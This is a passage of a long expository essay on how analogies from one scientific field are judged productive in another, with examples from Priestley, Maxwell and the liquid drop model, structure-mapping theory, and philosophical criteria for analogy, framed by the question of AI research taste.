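# Can AI judge which cross-domain analogies are scientifically productive?

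## What makes an analogy scientifically productive

An analogy is a comparison that shows how two things or systems are alike. Scientists use analogies to apply what they know about one system to another they understand less well, as Darwin did when he reasoned from the breeding of domestic animals to natural selection. Some analogies have opened up whole fields, but many others have led nowhere, and it can take years to find out which are productive. Now that AI systems take part in research, one question is whether they can identify the promising analogies before anyone has tried them.

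An eighteenth-century argument about electricity is a compact example of an analogy with all its parts. The English chemist Joseph Priestley, in *The History and Present State of Electricity, with Original Experiments*, described an experiment that Benjamin Franklin had asked him to repeat. He electrified a tin quart pot on an insulating stool and lowered into it a pair of pith balls on the end of a glass stick. The balls hung where he had put them inside the pot, and swung to the sides only when he raised their threads above the rim. Priestley asked whether one might not infer that electric attraction is "subject to the same laws with that of gravitation", and so weakens with the square of the distance. He reasoned from a known theorem about gravity, that if the earth were a hollow shell, a body inside it would be pulled no more to one side than to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's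 *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) dates the argument to 1769, the year of a later edition, but Priestley's book first appeared in 1767.

The theorem depends on the exponent in the law of force. A narrow double cone drawn through any point inside a uniform spherical shell cuts out one patch of shell on each side. The area of a patch grows as the square of its distance r from the point, so if the force falls off as 1/rⁿ, each patch pulls in proportion to r²/rⁿ. When n is 2, the distance drops out and the two pulls cancel. When n is slightly more than 2, the nearer patch pulls harder, and when n is slightly less, the farther one does, so there is a net force on a body at that point, towards or away from the centre. Inferring the law from the experiment is less secure. *History, mathematics and physics* (2026) points out that although an inverse square law guarantees that a closed conductor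 has no charge inside it, the absence of charge inside does not strictly guarantee the law.

Priestley had given a reason for his guess, and others tested it. Henry Cavendish used a closed version of the pot, a globe inside a conducting shell, with a wire connecting the two. He concluded that the exponent could not differ from 2 by more than about 1/50, according to *No actual measurement ... was required* (2016). Charles-Augustin Coulomb measured the force directly with a torsion balance in 1785. *Editing Cavendish* (2015) reports that James Clerk Maxwell, a century after Priestley, still considered the absence of charge inside a conductor better evidence for the law than Coulomb's measurements.

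### The parts of an analogy

In Priestley's argument, gravity is the source, the field the analogy borrows from, and electricity is the target, the field he applied it to. The mapping pairs objects and relations in the source with those in the target. Here it pairs the hollow earth with the tin pot, the body inside with the pith balls, and gravitational pull with electric force. This is a cross-domain analogy because the source and target are different fields. The inverse square law is the candidate inference, something true of the source that the mapping suggests may be true of the target.

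| Source: gravity | Target: electricity | Status in 1767 |
|---|---|---|
| A body inside a hollow shell feels no net pull | Pith balls inside a charged pot do not move | Positive analogy |
| The force acts at a distance and weakens with it | The same | Positive analogy |
| The force only attracts | The force attracts and repels | Negative analogy |
| The matter of the shell stays where it is | Charge moves freely through metal | Negative analogy |
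| The force falls with the square of the distance | Unknown | Neutral analogy |

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between source and target the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still unsettled for the target, and all candidate inferences come from it. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued that the creative use of models in science depends on this neutral part. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), a study of the analogies that the economist Irving Fisher used to model money, argues that the negative part matters too. Priestley's case supports this. A critic in 1767 could fairly have objected that a pot is not a sphere and that charge, unlike rock, can move. But the second difference makes up for the first, because under an inverse square law, charge that is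 free to move spreads over a closed conductor of any shape until the force inside vanishes.

Surface similarity is likeness in the attributes of objects, such as colour, shape or subject matter, while structural similarity is likeness in how objects are related, especially in causes and constraints. A tin pot and an imaginary earth have very little in common on the surface except that both are hollow, but in each, every part of the wall acts on a body inside and the actions cancel. By contrast, the lines on Mars that reminded observers of canals on earth were similar in how they looked, and there were no canals. The philosopher of science John Norton (2011) includes this example among several failed analogies in *Analogy*.

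Shared structure does not guarantee that an analogy will be productive. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists concluded that light, which is also a wave, must have a medium too. They called it the ether, but it does not exist. Norton remarks that such analogies look quite strong until more facts are known. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed formal criteria for telling strong analogies from weak ones, but an analogy can score well on these criteria without being productive.

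### Four abilities that come apart

To use an analogy productively, a scientist has to recall a suitable source, map it onto the target, judge whether the resulting inference is plausible, and predict whether it is worth pursuing. These are different abilities, though people often treat them as one and call it analogical reasoning. There is good evidence that someone can have one of these abilities without having the next.

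Recall is the weak point in human analogy, because people often miss a useful source they already have in memory when it doesn't resemble the new situation on the surface. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino that used popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. The participants read about a new situation with the same underlying structure as one of the films and had to come up with a persuasive analogy for it. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not. People who know a field well get better at recalling cases by structure alone.

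People are much better at mapping analogies based on shared relations than at recalling them, which they mostly fail to do. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults interpreting an analogy tend to keep the relations and drop the attributes, and that they judge an analogy sounder when the two sides share a connected system of relations.

An inference is plausible if there is some reason to believe it before any test. Gentner lists the usual checks: the mapping must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what is known about the target, and it should be relevant to the goal, if there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". The first is a degree of probability, as when Darwin wrote that the analogy with breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". The second is a judgment that an idea deserves serious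 consideration, without assigning it a probability, which is the most that Priestley's argument could establish.

Whether an idea deserves years of work is a further matter. Rune Nyrup, in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, argues that analogies often give scientists a reason to pursue a model without giving them a reason to believe it. What seems to be an earlier version of the paper, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, puts the choice in terms of expected value. In slightly simplified form, the value of pursuing a hypothesis H is

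P(H true) × V(true) + P(H false) × V(false) − C

where C is the cost of the work. V(true) is the average value of the ways an inquiry can end if H is true (scientists accept it, wrongly reject it, or stay undecided), with each ending weighted by its chance. V(false) is the same average for the case in which H is false. Plausibility enters only through the two probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one idea has a 50 percent chance of being true, would be worth 2 units and costs 1.5 to test, while another has a 5 percent chance, would be worth 100 and costs 2. If the tests are reliable and a false idea yields nothing, the likelier idea loses half a unit on average and the unlikely one gains 3. A higher probability can even count against pursuit, for instance when a hypothesis would be easy to refute and very hard to confirm, or when its falsity would be the more interesting discovery.

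Nyrup's test case is the liquid drop model of the atomic nucleus. In 1928 and 1929 George Gamow proposed treating the nucleus as a small drop of water, with surface tension holding its particles together. He tried to calculate the binding energies of the elements from this model, and the resulting curve had roughly the right shape but was reasonably accurate only for the lighter elements. When he added the electrons that physicists then believed were in the nucleus, he ran into a paradox he could not resolve, and by the summer of 1930 he was turning to other things. Ernest Rutherford supported the model even though he called it "admittedly imperfect and speculative". Werner Heisenberg and Carl von Weizsäcker revised it after the neutron was discovered in 1932. Niels Bohr adapted it to artificial radioactivity, and in 1938–39 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain nuclear fission,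 which was unknown when Gamow began.

Wesley Salmon and Paul Bartha have defended different forms of a rival account, in which the analogy made the model worth pursuing by making it more likely to be true. Nyrup finds little evidence that physicists in 1930 thought the model more likely to be true than its competitors. In his view, the analogy gave them a way of modelling that they already understood, which made the work take less effort and any eventual explanation easier to grasp. A single case cannot show that probability never matters, and probability remains a term in the formula. But the case does show that a judgement of plausibility in 1930 could fall far short of forecasting what the model would be useful for in 1939. People who ask whether AI can recognise productive analogies are asking whether it can make that kind of forecast.

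### What counts as paying off

Priestley called analogy "our best guide" in science and held that every discovery not made by accident had come through it. But he counted only discoveries, which leaves out the analogies that led to nothing. To score forecasts of which analogies will be productive, we need to count those failures too, and so we need to define success. "Productive" has at least four meanings here, and an analogy can be productive in one sense but not in another.

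The strictest meaning of "productive" is a confirmed prediction, where the candidate inference turns out to be true. Priestley's analogy meets this standard. Gamow's does poorly, at least at first, because most of the binding energies it gave for heavier elements were wrong. A looser meaning is a transferred method, where a technique from the source works in the target whether or not the two are fundamentally alike. The liquid drop model clearly succeeds by this standard. Physicists never supposed that a nucleus was made of anything like water, but they explained fission by calculating as if it were.

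The analogy between heat and a flowing fluid is false in general, but it gave scientists a useful method because it held in the cases where they applied it. Heat moves from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid runs from high pressure to low, and this comparison strongly influenced the theory of heat conduction. It also suggested that heat is a substance that cannot be created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had disproved this by showing that heat and work convert into each other. The mathematics of conduction survived because the total amount of heat does stay the same when heat merely spreads through a solid and does no work.

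An analogy can also be productive by sustaining a research programme, shaping what people look for over many years. But rewarding duration alone is risky, because a misleading analogy can sustain a programme for just as long. Physicists compared atoms to tuning forks for a long time before quantum theory gave atomic spectra a quite different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a failure can still set the stage for discovery, since new results stand out against the expectations it created. It also warns of misleading analogies that become "entrenched and self-perpetuating" because researchers gather data to fit them.

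Later citations are the easiest measure of an analogy's productivity to collect, but also the weakest. They measure attention, which a paper can get because its author is well known or because it is conspicuously wrong. They also apply to the whole paper, even when the analogy takes up only one paragraph.

A workable definition draws on the first three meanings and adds a condition. A productive analogy leads to a confirmed result, a working method or a lasting line of research that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Even Priestley's analogy may not meet this condition. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, warned against rating the discovery of the electrical force law as highly as that of the law of gravity. Newton had already spread the idea of explaining nature by forces, and people had seen from the start that it suited electricity. Cavendish and Coulomb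 might have looked for an inverse square law even without Priestley's pith-ball experiment. His inference was correct, but it is hard to say how much it hastened later work. The verdict also depends on when the analogy is judged, since someone assessing the liquid drop model in 1931 would have called it a disappointment.

### Research taste and AI systems

Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which research is worth doing. It covers choosing problems, methods and experiments, as well as judging analogies. A person or program could be very good at choosing experiments but poor at judging ideas borrowed from another field.

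A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and carry out long tasks with other software. Its training text spans nearly every science, so it can compare a source from one field with a target from another, even when few specialists know both.

In automated alignment research, AI systems study how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. There are more possible research directions than anyone has the computing time to try, so whoever runs the research, human or AI, has to choose among them before seeing the results.

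## How to assess an analogy before it is tested

Until someone tests an analogy, the only evidence about it is what people already know of its source and target. Psychologists have developed ways to measure the structure the two share. Philosophers have asked when shared structure is a reason to take an inference seriously, and they disagree about whether a general test for this is possible.

### Measuring shared structure

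In 1983 Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory, which treats an analogy as a claim that a system of relations known in the source also holds in the target. Objects are matched by the roles they play, so they need not look alike. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give this example: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fido pairs with Fluffy because both chase, and Fluffy pairs with Squeaky because both are chased. This follows from parallel connectivity, the requirement that if two relations correspond, the things that fill the same roles in them must correspond too. The theory also requires one-to-one pairing, so no item may have two partners. Since the Fluffy of the first sentence is paired with Squeaky, she cannot also pair with herself in the second, even though that is the closest resemblance.

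Several mappings often satisfy both rules. Gentner then favours the most systematic one, in which higher-order relations (relations between relations) connect the matched relations. For example, "the difference in pressure makes the water flow" links a comparison of pressures to a movement of water. Unlike most lists of separate likenesses, a connected system of this kind supports predictions.

The theory has existed as a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, since 1986. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) shows how the program compares flowing water with flowing heat. In the source, a pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial. In the target, a metal bar joins a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube. Someone first has to write out both situations as statements. The description of the source includes the facts that the pressure is greater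 in the beaker than in the vial, that water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe, and that the difference in pressure causes the flow. It also includes two facts that have no bearing on the flow, that the beaker is wider than the vial and that water is a liquid with a flat top. The description of the target includes the facts that the coffee is hotter than the ice cube, that heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar, and that coffee is a liquid with a flat top, but it gives no cause for the heat flow.

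The program then works as follows.

1. It pairs each relation in the source with every relation of the same name in the target, and then pairs the things they relate. "Greater than" occurs twice in the source, so the difference in temperature matches both the difference in pressure and the difference in width.
2. For each match, it works out which pairs of objects the match implies and which other matches conflict with it. If the coffee pairs with the beaker, it cannot also pair with the water. The program discards any match between relations whose parts cannot pair up.
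3. It merges compatible matches into the largest consistent mappings it can, beginning with matches that belong to the same structure in the source.
4. It looks for statements in the source that connect to a mapping but have no counterpart in the target, and carries them over with the target's objects put in. These are the candidate inferences.
5. It scores each mapping.

The program produces three mappings. The first pairs pressure with temperature, beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, and pipe with bar. The second pairs width with temperature, and the third pairs water with coffee because both are liquids with flat tops. The flow of heat would also have fit the width mapping, but the program merges flow with pressure first because, in the source, the difference in pressure causes the water to flow.

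To score a mapping, the program gives each match in it an evidence score between 0 and 1. A match between two relations gets 0.5 if they have the same name and 0.3 if they have the same depth of structure beneath them. A match gets 0.4 if everything it directly connects is a simple object. Two pieces of evidence a and b combine to a + b − ab, so the total never exceeds 1. The match between the difference in pressure and the difference in temperature gets 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.65. Each match also passes 80 percent of its evidence down to the matches directly beneath it. The match between the beaker's pressure and the coffee's temperature receives 0.52 this way and has 0.4 of its own, for a total of 0.4 + 0.52 − 0.208 = 0.712.

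| Match in the pressure mapping | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Difference in pressure and difference in temperature | 0.650 |
| Pressure in beaker and temperature of coffee | 0.712 |
| Pressure in vial and temperature of ice cube | 0.712 |
| Flow of water and flow of heat | 0.790 |
| Beaker and coffee | 0.932 |
| Vial and ice cube | 0.932 |
| Water and heat | 0.632 |
| Pipe and bar | 0.632 |
| Total | 5.99 |

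Beaker and coffee score so high because several matched relations sit above them and all pass evidence down. The width mapping totals 3.94 and the water-to-coffee mapping 2.44. The highest-scoring mapping is also the only one with a candidate inference, which is that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. The current version of the program uses a different scale, on which Gentner and Forbus give the pressure cluster 0.98 and the other two 0.02 and 0.0004. This version can also match relations that are only similar in meaning, so it can count both racing around after someone and texting them repeatedly as pursuit.

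The result depends heavily on how the two situations are described. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that if the question had been how much heat a metal ball and a marble can hold, width would have belonged in the mapping, because it affects how much a container holds. They also note that the program treats "the block is red" and "the colour of the block is red" differently, although the two are logically equivalent. In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the real creativity lay in the hand-written descriptions. For the past two decades, other programs have mostly generated the descriptions from text, sketches or images. That answers the suspicion that researchers tailor each example, but the description still determines what can match. In an open research problem, the most important relation may be one that nobody has described yet.

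The program's score is meant to measure the quality of a match, "not validity or potential usefulness". Other methods must check whether an inference is true or relevant, because the program has no built-in knowledge of subjects such as water or heat. It does discard an inference that merely reverses a fact in the description of the target. For example, it rejects the inference that the planet is heavier than the sun if the description says that the sun is heavier.

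### How people recall and rate analogies

People rely on shared relations more when they judge an analogy than when they recall one. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) set out to separate what brings a past case to mind from what makes it seem a sound match, and predicted that soundness would depend on shared relations. According to the summary of this and similar experiments in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026), people who have just read about a battle tend to recall other stories with soldiers and tanks, but they rate a story about politics or science as a sounder match if it has the same underlying logic. Similar characters and settings seem to prompt most such remindings, according to *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009).

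The best-known demonstration is a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in the way. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most participants did not think of using the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help.

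Critics replied that memory tests are artificial. Gentner reports that people produced many more analogies when Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked them to argue for a position. But they may have invented these analogies on the spot instead of remembering them. Trench and Minervino's experiment addressed that doubt by using popular films the participants already knew.

Micah Goldwater and colleagues (2021) asked experts and novices to complete the sentence "a floating balloon is like __ because __". According to Liu and colleagues, novices typically named other things in the air, such as a kite or a leaf. Expert geoscientists overwhelmingly chose cases with the same mechanism, in which something less dense rises through something denser, like warm water in a cold sea. The experts were working within their own subject, so the experiment does not show that a geoscientist would do equally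 well with a source from economics.

People also feel very quickly that a comparison makes sense. Phillip Wolff and Gentner showed people metaphors such as "some salesmen are bulldozers", either in their original order or reversed. People who had to answer within half a second found both versions equally comprehensible, though they rejected scrambled sentences. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the original. Gentner and Forbus take this as evidence that people first align the two sides and only later project inferences from one to the other. If they are right, a person can find a comparison apt before working out what it implies.

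These findings limit what human ratings can establish. People judge whether an analogy is sound largely by the shared relations that the Structure-Mapping Engine also scores, so agreement between human ratings and the engine's scores is not independent evidence that the inference is true. Judges also see a skewed sample of analogies, because people tend to miss sources that differ on the surface from the target.

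### Which similarities bear on the conclusion

In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein constructed an analogy between swans and line segments that has no value even though its structure is flawless. It matches the relation "has the same colour as" between swans with "is congruent with" (has the same length as) between line segments. Both relations follow the same logical rules. Each thing bears the relation to itself. If A bears it to B, then B bears it to A, and if A bears it to B and B to C, then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so by analogy congruent line segments should too, which is absurd.

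The Structure-Mapping Engine would not match these relations because they have different names. But if someone describes both as equivalence relations, the general term for relations with those three properties, the higher-order structure matches perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that higher-order relations can be easy to find. Swans and lines do share this structure, but it has nothing to do with why swans gather.

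More shared structure can even weaken an inference, because systematicity doesn't measure whether a shared factor helps or hinders the outcome. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay reasoned that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is probably colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars has more in common with Antarctica and the analogy with it is more systematic. But cold makes life harder, so the case for life on ancient Mars is better.

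Textbook rules for judging analogies are little help with such cases, partly because the rules conflict. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since like the earth they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. The philosopher Susan Stebbing applied the rule that a modest conclusion needs less support, and found the argument "not unplausible" because Reid concluded so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it under another standard rule, that ignorance weakens an analogy, because people knew so little about the planets.

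Hesse proposed three more precise conditions in 1966. First, the source and target must share some observable properties, which she called a material analogy. In a merely formal analogy, they share only the form of their equations, as when the voltage across a wire equals the current times a constant and the pressure along a pipe equals the flow times a constant. The second is a causal condition, which requires the shared properties to be causally connected, within the source, to the property being inferred in the target. Third, there must be no essential difference, so the target must not be known to lack the properties and causes that matter most in the source.

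Bartha replaces these with two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source between the known similarities and the property to be inferred. The connection can be causal, but it can also be a mathematical proof, a function or a statistical correlation. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that we have no compelling reason to think the same connection could not hold in the target.

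Franklin's argument about lightning illustrates how Hesse and Bartha differ. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. For example, both give light, move swiftly in crooked lines, travel through metals, make a noise, kill animals and set fire to flammable substances. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, and Franklin called for an experiment to find out whether it also attracts lightning.

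| Condition | Franklin's lightning | Achinstein's swans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared observable properties (Hesse) | Met: he lists twelve | Not met: only the logic of the relations agrees |
| Causal connection in the source (Hesse) | Not met: nobody knew of one in 1749 | Not met |
| No essential difference (Hesse) | Met, as far as anyone knew | Does not arise, as there is no causal story to compare |
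| Prior association (Bartha) | Met by correlation: the twelve properties and attraction to points occur together | Not met: the logic of "same colour" does not explain grouping |
| Potential for generalisation (Bartha) | Met: no known difference gave a reason to expect otherwise | Does not arise, as there is no connection to generalise |

Both accounts correctly reject the swan analogy. But Hesse's causal condition also rules out Franklin's analogy, even though his prediction was correct. Her ban on essential differences likewise rules out the useful comparison of heat to a fluid once physicists knew that heat is not conserved. Bartha's conditions allow Franklin's analogy because they accept a correlation, but they leave more to the judge, who has to decide which correlations are strong enough and which differences matter.

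Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, uses an example from geometry to show how a judge should proceed. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests the conjecture that the cube has the largest volume among boxes whose edges have a given total length. The judge assesses the conjecture by examining a proof of the known result, not by counting similarities between rectangles and boxes. If the sides of the rectangle are x and y and x + y = c, the area is x(c − x), which is greatest when its rate of change, c − 2x, is zero. Then x = c/2 and the rectangle is a square. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about finding the maximum of a function of one variable. Boxes have a formula for volume, a fixed sum of edges and a similar theorem for functions of two variables. Since everything the proof relies on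 has a counterpart, the conjecture deserves attention, and it is in fact true.

### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that no general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. Under the simplest scheme, if two things share property M and one of them also has property P, we infer that the other has P too. Logicians saw long ago that this permits far too many inferences, and some added the requirement that M be causally connected to P. Even with that requirement, the scheme would lead us to infer wrongly that whales have gills, since fish have gills because they live underwater and whales live underwater too.

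Hesse and Bartha add further conditions, and in Norton's view each one creates a new problem. A formal test that requires a causal connection needs a formal account of causation, and Hesse listed several rival accounts. Bartha's version also needs accounts of explanation, function and correlation. However elaborate the scheme becomes, a person eventually has to weigh the considerations against each other by intuition.

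Norton proposes that facts about the particular case, rather than a general rule about similarity, justify an analogical inference. He calls the relevant fact the "fact of analogy". It is true of both systems and is enough to support the inference. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright region, just as sunrise on earth lights the mountain tops before the plains. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Given that fact, the height of a lunar mountain follows from geometry. A ray that grazes a moon of radius R and strikes a peak at a distance d beyond the edge of the light reaches a height of √(R² + d²) − R. Galileo calculated that the highest mountains rose four miles. His reasoning was still uncertain, because he had to assume that nothing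 else could produce the same pattern of light, but no rule about similarity could have removed that uncertainty.

Norton finds that scientists and engineers treat analogies this way. The Reynolds analogy, for example, compares how a fluid moving through a pipe loses momentum to the walls with how it loses heat to them. Its modern form is the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Engineers learned by measuring that it is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow and that it fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

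The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf did the same with the liquid drop model of the nucleus. They listed three similarities between a nucleus and a drop, but thought the analogy was "probably" only superficial, because particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics and molecules in a drop move classically. They then derived predictions from the model instead of weighing the similarities against the differences, and found that it described the excited states of nuclei poorly but the limit of stability against fission well. The model predicts that a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in total becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches about 42. The common form of uranium has a value close to 36, which is near enough to the limit to explain why it splits easily.

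Bartha agrees that there is no universal scheme and says that he never meant to offer one. His main objection is that in many analogies nobody knows the fact of analogy when the argument begins. Galileo already understood how light and shadow behave, but the nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks had no independent reason to think that the two worked alike. That was the hypothesis they wanted to investigate, and it led them to look for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light that hydrogen emits. Archaeologists are in a similar position when they use the religious images of the San people of southern Africa to interpret European cave paintings about 20,000 years old. The generalization "Humans use certain images for religious purposes" is too broad to support the interpretation, and a more exact one is hard to formulate. Bartha argues that if Norton were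 right, such arguments would have no warrant, yet experts consider some of them reasonable.

Bartha's position on this point is stronger than Norton's, at least for choosing among ideas that nobody has tried. Norton's advice to investigate the facts is sound, but someone must first decide whether to fund that investigation. Blatt and Weisskopf judged the liquid drop analogy by comparing its predictions with data, so their verdict could not have guided Gamow.

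Bartha offers a test that a judge can apply earlier. The judge first identifies the critical factors, which are the features of the source that are essential to the connection found there. The analogy passes if at least one critical factor is known to have a counterpart in the target and none is known to lack one. Bartha imagines an advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but sceptical critic, who looks for a critical factor that the target lacks. Passing means that the conclusion is a serious possibility, worth investigating. The test is only as good as the choice of critical factors, and Norton's complaint still applies, because choosing them requires knowledge of the subject that no scheme supplies.

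Bartha also explains why passing is a reason to take an analogy seriously. If we had known as little about the source as we now know about the target, it would have been a mistake to dismiss the property in question, because the source turned out to have it. The target now looks just as the source would have looked, as far as the critical factors go, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the property there too. Because this reasoning starts from a source that has the property, it can show that an inference is a serious possibility, but not how often such possibilities turn out to be real.

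### From a plausible inference to worthwhile work

The tuning-fork analogy was plausible but still failed. A careful critic of the time would have struggled to name a critical factor that atoms were known to lack, because the relevant difference came from quantum mechanics, which had not yet been developed. An assessment made in advance can account only for known differences, and in a young field many important ones are unknown.

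None of these tests measures the resources needed to pursue an analogy or the benefits of doing so, which Nyrup's formula also takes into account. Franklin's question would have merited an experiment even if the twelve similarities had persuaded nobody, because settling it took little effort relative to the value of a positive answer. The Reynolds analogy is useful because the drop in pressure along a pipe is much easier to measure than the transfer of heat through its walls, so engineers can measure the pressure drop and calculate the heat transfer. If the two were equally easy to measure, the analogy would be of little use, but its score for shared structure would be the same. With cave paintings, even a strong analogy may never lead to a decisive test, because researchers can no longer ask the painters.

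The structural score and the philosophers' conditions are therefore more useful for rejecting analogies than for ranking them. A structural check can expose a mapping that pairs one object with two counterparts or rests only on appearance. Asking how the shared features produce the result in the source rules out the swan example. Asking what the target lacks may reveal a fatal difference before anyone spends money. Bartha suggests that individual fields develop their own working criteria, as archaeologists have begun to do, and such criteria could catch faults that a general test would miss. But if forty analogies pass every check and a laboratory has resources for only three, the checks don't help it choose among them.

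Passing these checks also does not establish how likely an analogy is to succeed. Hesse, Bartha and Norton argue from selected examples, many of them famous because the analogy succeeded or failed conspicuously. Such examples can refute a proposed rule, as Franklin's example refutes Hesse's causal condition. Estimating how often plausible analogies prove productive would also require the ordinary, forgotten ones that passed the same checks.

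## Which analogies paid off in past science

Historians have studied a few scientific analogies in enough detail to reconstruct what the scientists knew and what came of the idea. The best-known include Maxwell's models of electromagnetism and Darwin's comparison of natural selection with breeding, which succeeded, and the comparison of atoms to tuning forks, which failed. Each case looks less clear-cut given what a judge could have known at the time. Recordings of scientists at work also suggest that famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

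### Maxwell's fluid and vortices

Michael Faraday pictured magnets and charged bodies as surrounded by lines of force, and Maxwell set out to turn this picture into mathematics. He opened *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, read in 1855 and 1856, by remarking that the state of electrical science "seems peculiarly unfavourable to speculation". *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* (Nappo, 2021) explains that Maxwell saw a danger in both of the usual ways to begin, because physicists who only look for equations that fit the data lose sight of the phenomena, and those who guess at a hidden mechanism become blind to awkward facts. His alternative was a "physical analogy", which borrows ideas from a better-known science without assuming that the two sets of phenomena are alike underneath.

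Maxwell first compared electric force to the flow of an imaginary incompressible fluid through tubes. The direction of a tube represents the direction of the force, and the speed of the flow represents its strength. Suppose fluid leaves a point at a steady rate S. The same amount must cross every sphere centred on that point, and a sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the speed at that distance is S/(4πr²). The speed falls with the square of the distance, as electric force does. An insulator that lets lines of force through easily corresponds to a region where the fluid meets less resistance. Karam et al. (2014) point out that William Thomson had investigated this analogy before Maxwell.

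In 1861–62 Maxwell published a more ambitious model. Faraday had found that a magnetic field turns the plane in which light vibrates, which suggested that something in the field was rotating. Maxwell therefore imagined space as full of tiny spinning cells, with small particles between them that let neighbouring cells spin in the same direction, like the idle wheels in a train of gears (Chalmers, 2001, *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity*).

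| Vortex model | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|
| Cells spinning around a line | Magnetic field along that line |
| Idle wheels moving from cell to cell | Current in a conductor |
| Cells distorted by idle wheels that cannot leave them | Electric field in an insulator |
| Surplus idle wheels where an insulator meets a conductor | Charge on the conductor |
| Idle wheels shifting while the distortion changes | Displacement current |

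The displacement current made the model famous. Ampère's law, curl B = 4πJ in modern notation, says how a magnetic field B circulates around an electric current J. A curl has no beginning or end, so the law can be exact only if every current flows in a closed loop. But a current that charges two metal plates stops at the gap between them. Maxwell added a term for the rate at which the electric field E changes:

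curl B = 4πJ + k ∂E/∂t

Here k is a constant that depends on the units. By 1864, Maxwell's version of the idea was that the changing field in the gap completes the loop. The model also let him calculate how fast a sideways wave would travel through his medium. In an elastic medium, this speed is the square root of the ratio of stiffness to density, which Maxwell could work out from electrical measurements. The result matched the speed of light. He wrote that "we can scarcely avoid the inference" that light is a wave in the same medium that causes electricity and magnetism. In the late 1880s, Heinrich Hertz confirmed that electromagnetic waves exist.

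Historians disagree about how much of this Maxwell owed to the analogy. In 1902 the physicist Pierre Duhem accused him of working backwards from the answer and pointed out an error of a factor of √2. Chalmers adds that the details of the model were flexible, so at best it predicted the speed of light to within a factor of about two. He also argues that the decisive idea was displaced electricity, which Maxwell took from Faraday and Ottaviano Mossotti, added to the model, and later described in almost the same words without the model. In the model, displaced electricity did not produce a magnetic field, as it must for electromagnetic waves to exist. In December 1861, before the second half of the paper was in print, Maxwell told a friend that he was trying to express what was known "without the aid of hypothesis". Longair, in *‘. . .a paper . . . I hold to be great guns’*, notes that by 1865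 the focus had moved from the "somewhat artificial" mechanical models to the fields themselves.

On the other side, the historian Daniel Siegel finds that Maxwell first presented the new term as a mechanical calculation of how many idle wheels move as the cells gradually deform. Nappo cites a letter in which Maxwell said he had worked out his formulas before he saw the measured number that gave the match. In *How Do Scientists Think*, Nersessian (2024) draws on archival records to argue that the models were an essential part of Maxwell's reasoning. Maxwell built his source in several rounds from fluid mechanics, machinery and electrical findings, rather than recalling a ready-made one.

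These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Siegel's evidence concerns where the term first appeared, while Chalmers's concerns why Maxwell thought it reasonable and what he needed later. The model probably helped Maxwell write down the term when he did, but nobody can say whether he would have found it without the model.

In 1856, a judge would have seen Maxwell's analogy as an elegant way to restate known results, with no new prediction to test. By 1862, the judge would have had more evidence. Ampère had experimented only with closed circuits, so his law might well need correcting for open ones, and the wave speed in Maxwell's model was strikingly close to the speed of light, even allowing for some flexibility in the model. Maxwell warned that he did not propose the model's idle wheels as "a mode of connexion existing in nature", so a judge who rejected the model because space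 could not contain such wheels would have done so for a reason he had already conceded. But nobody had direct evidence of a displacement current until Hertz's experiments, a quarter of a century later.

### Darwin and the breeders

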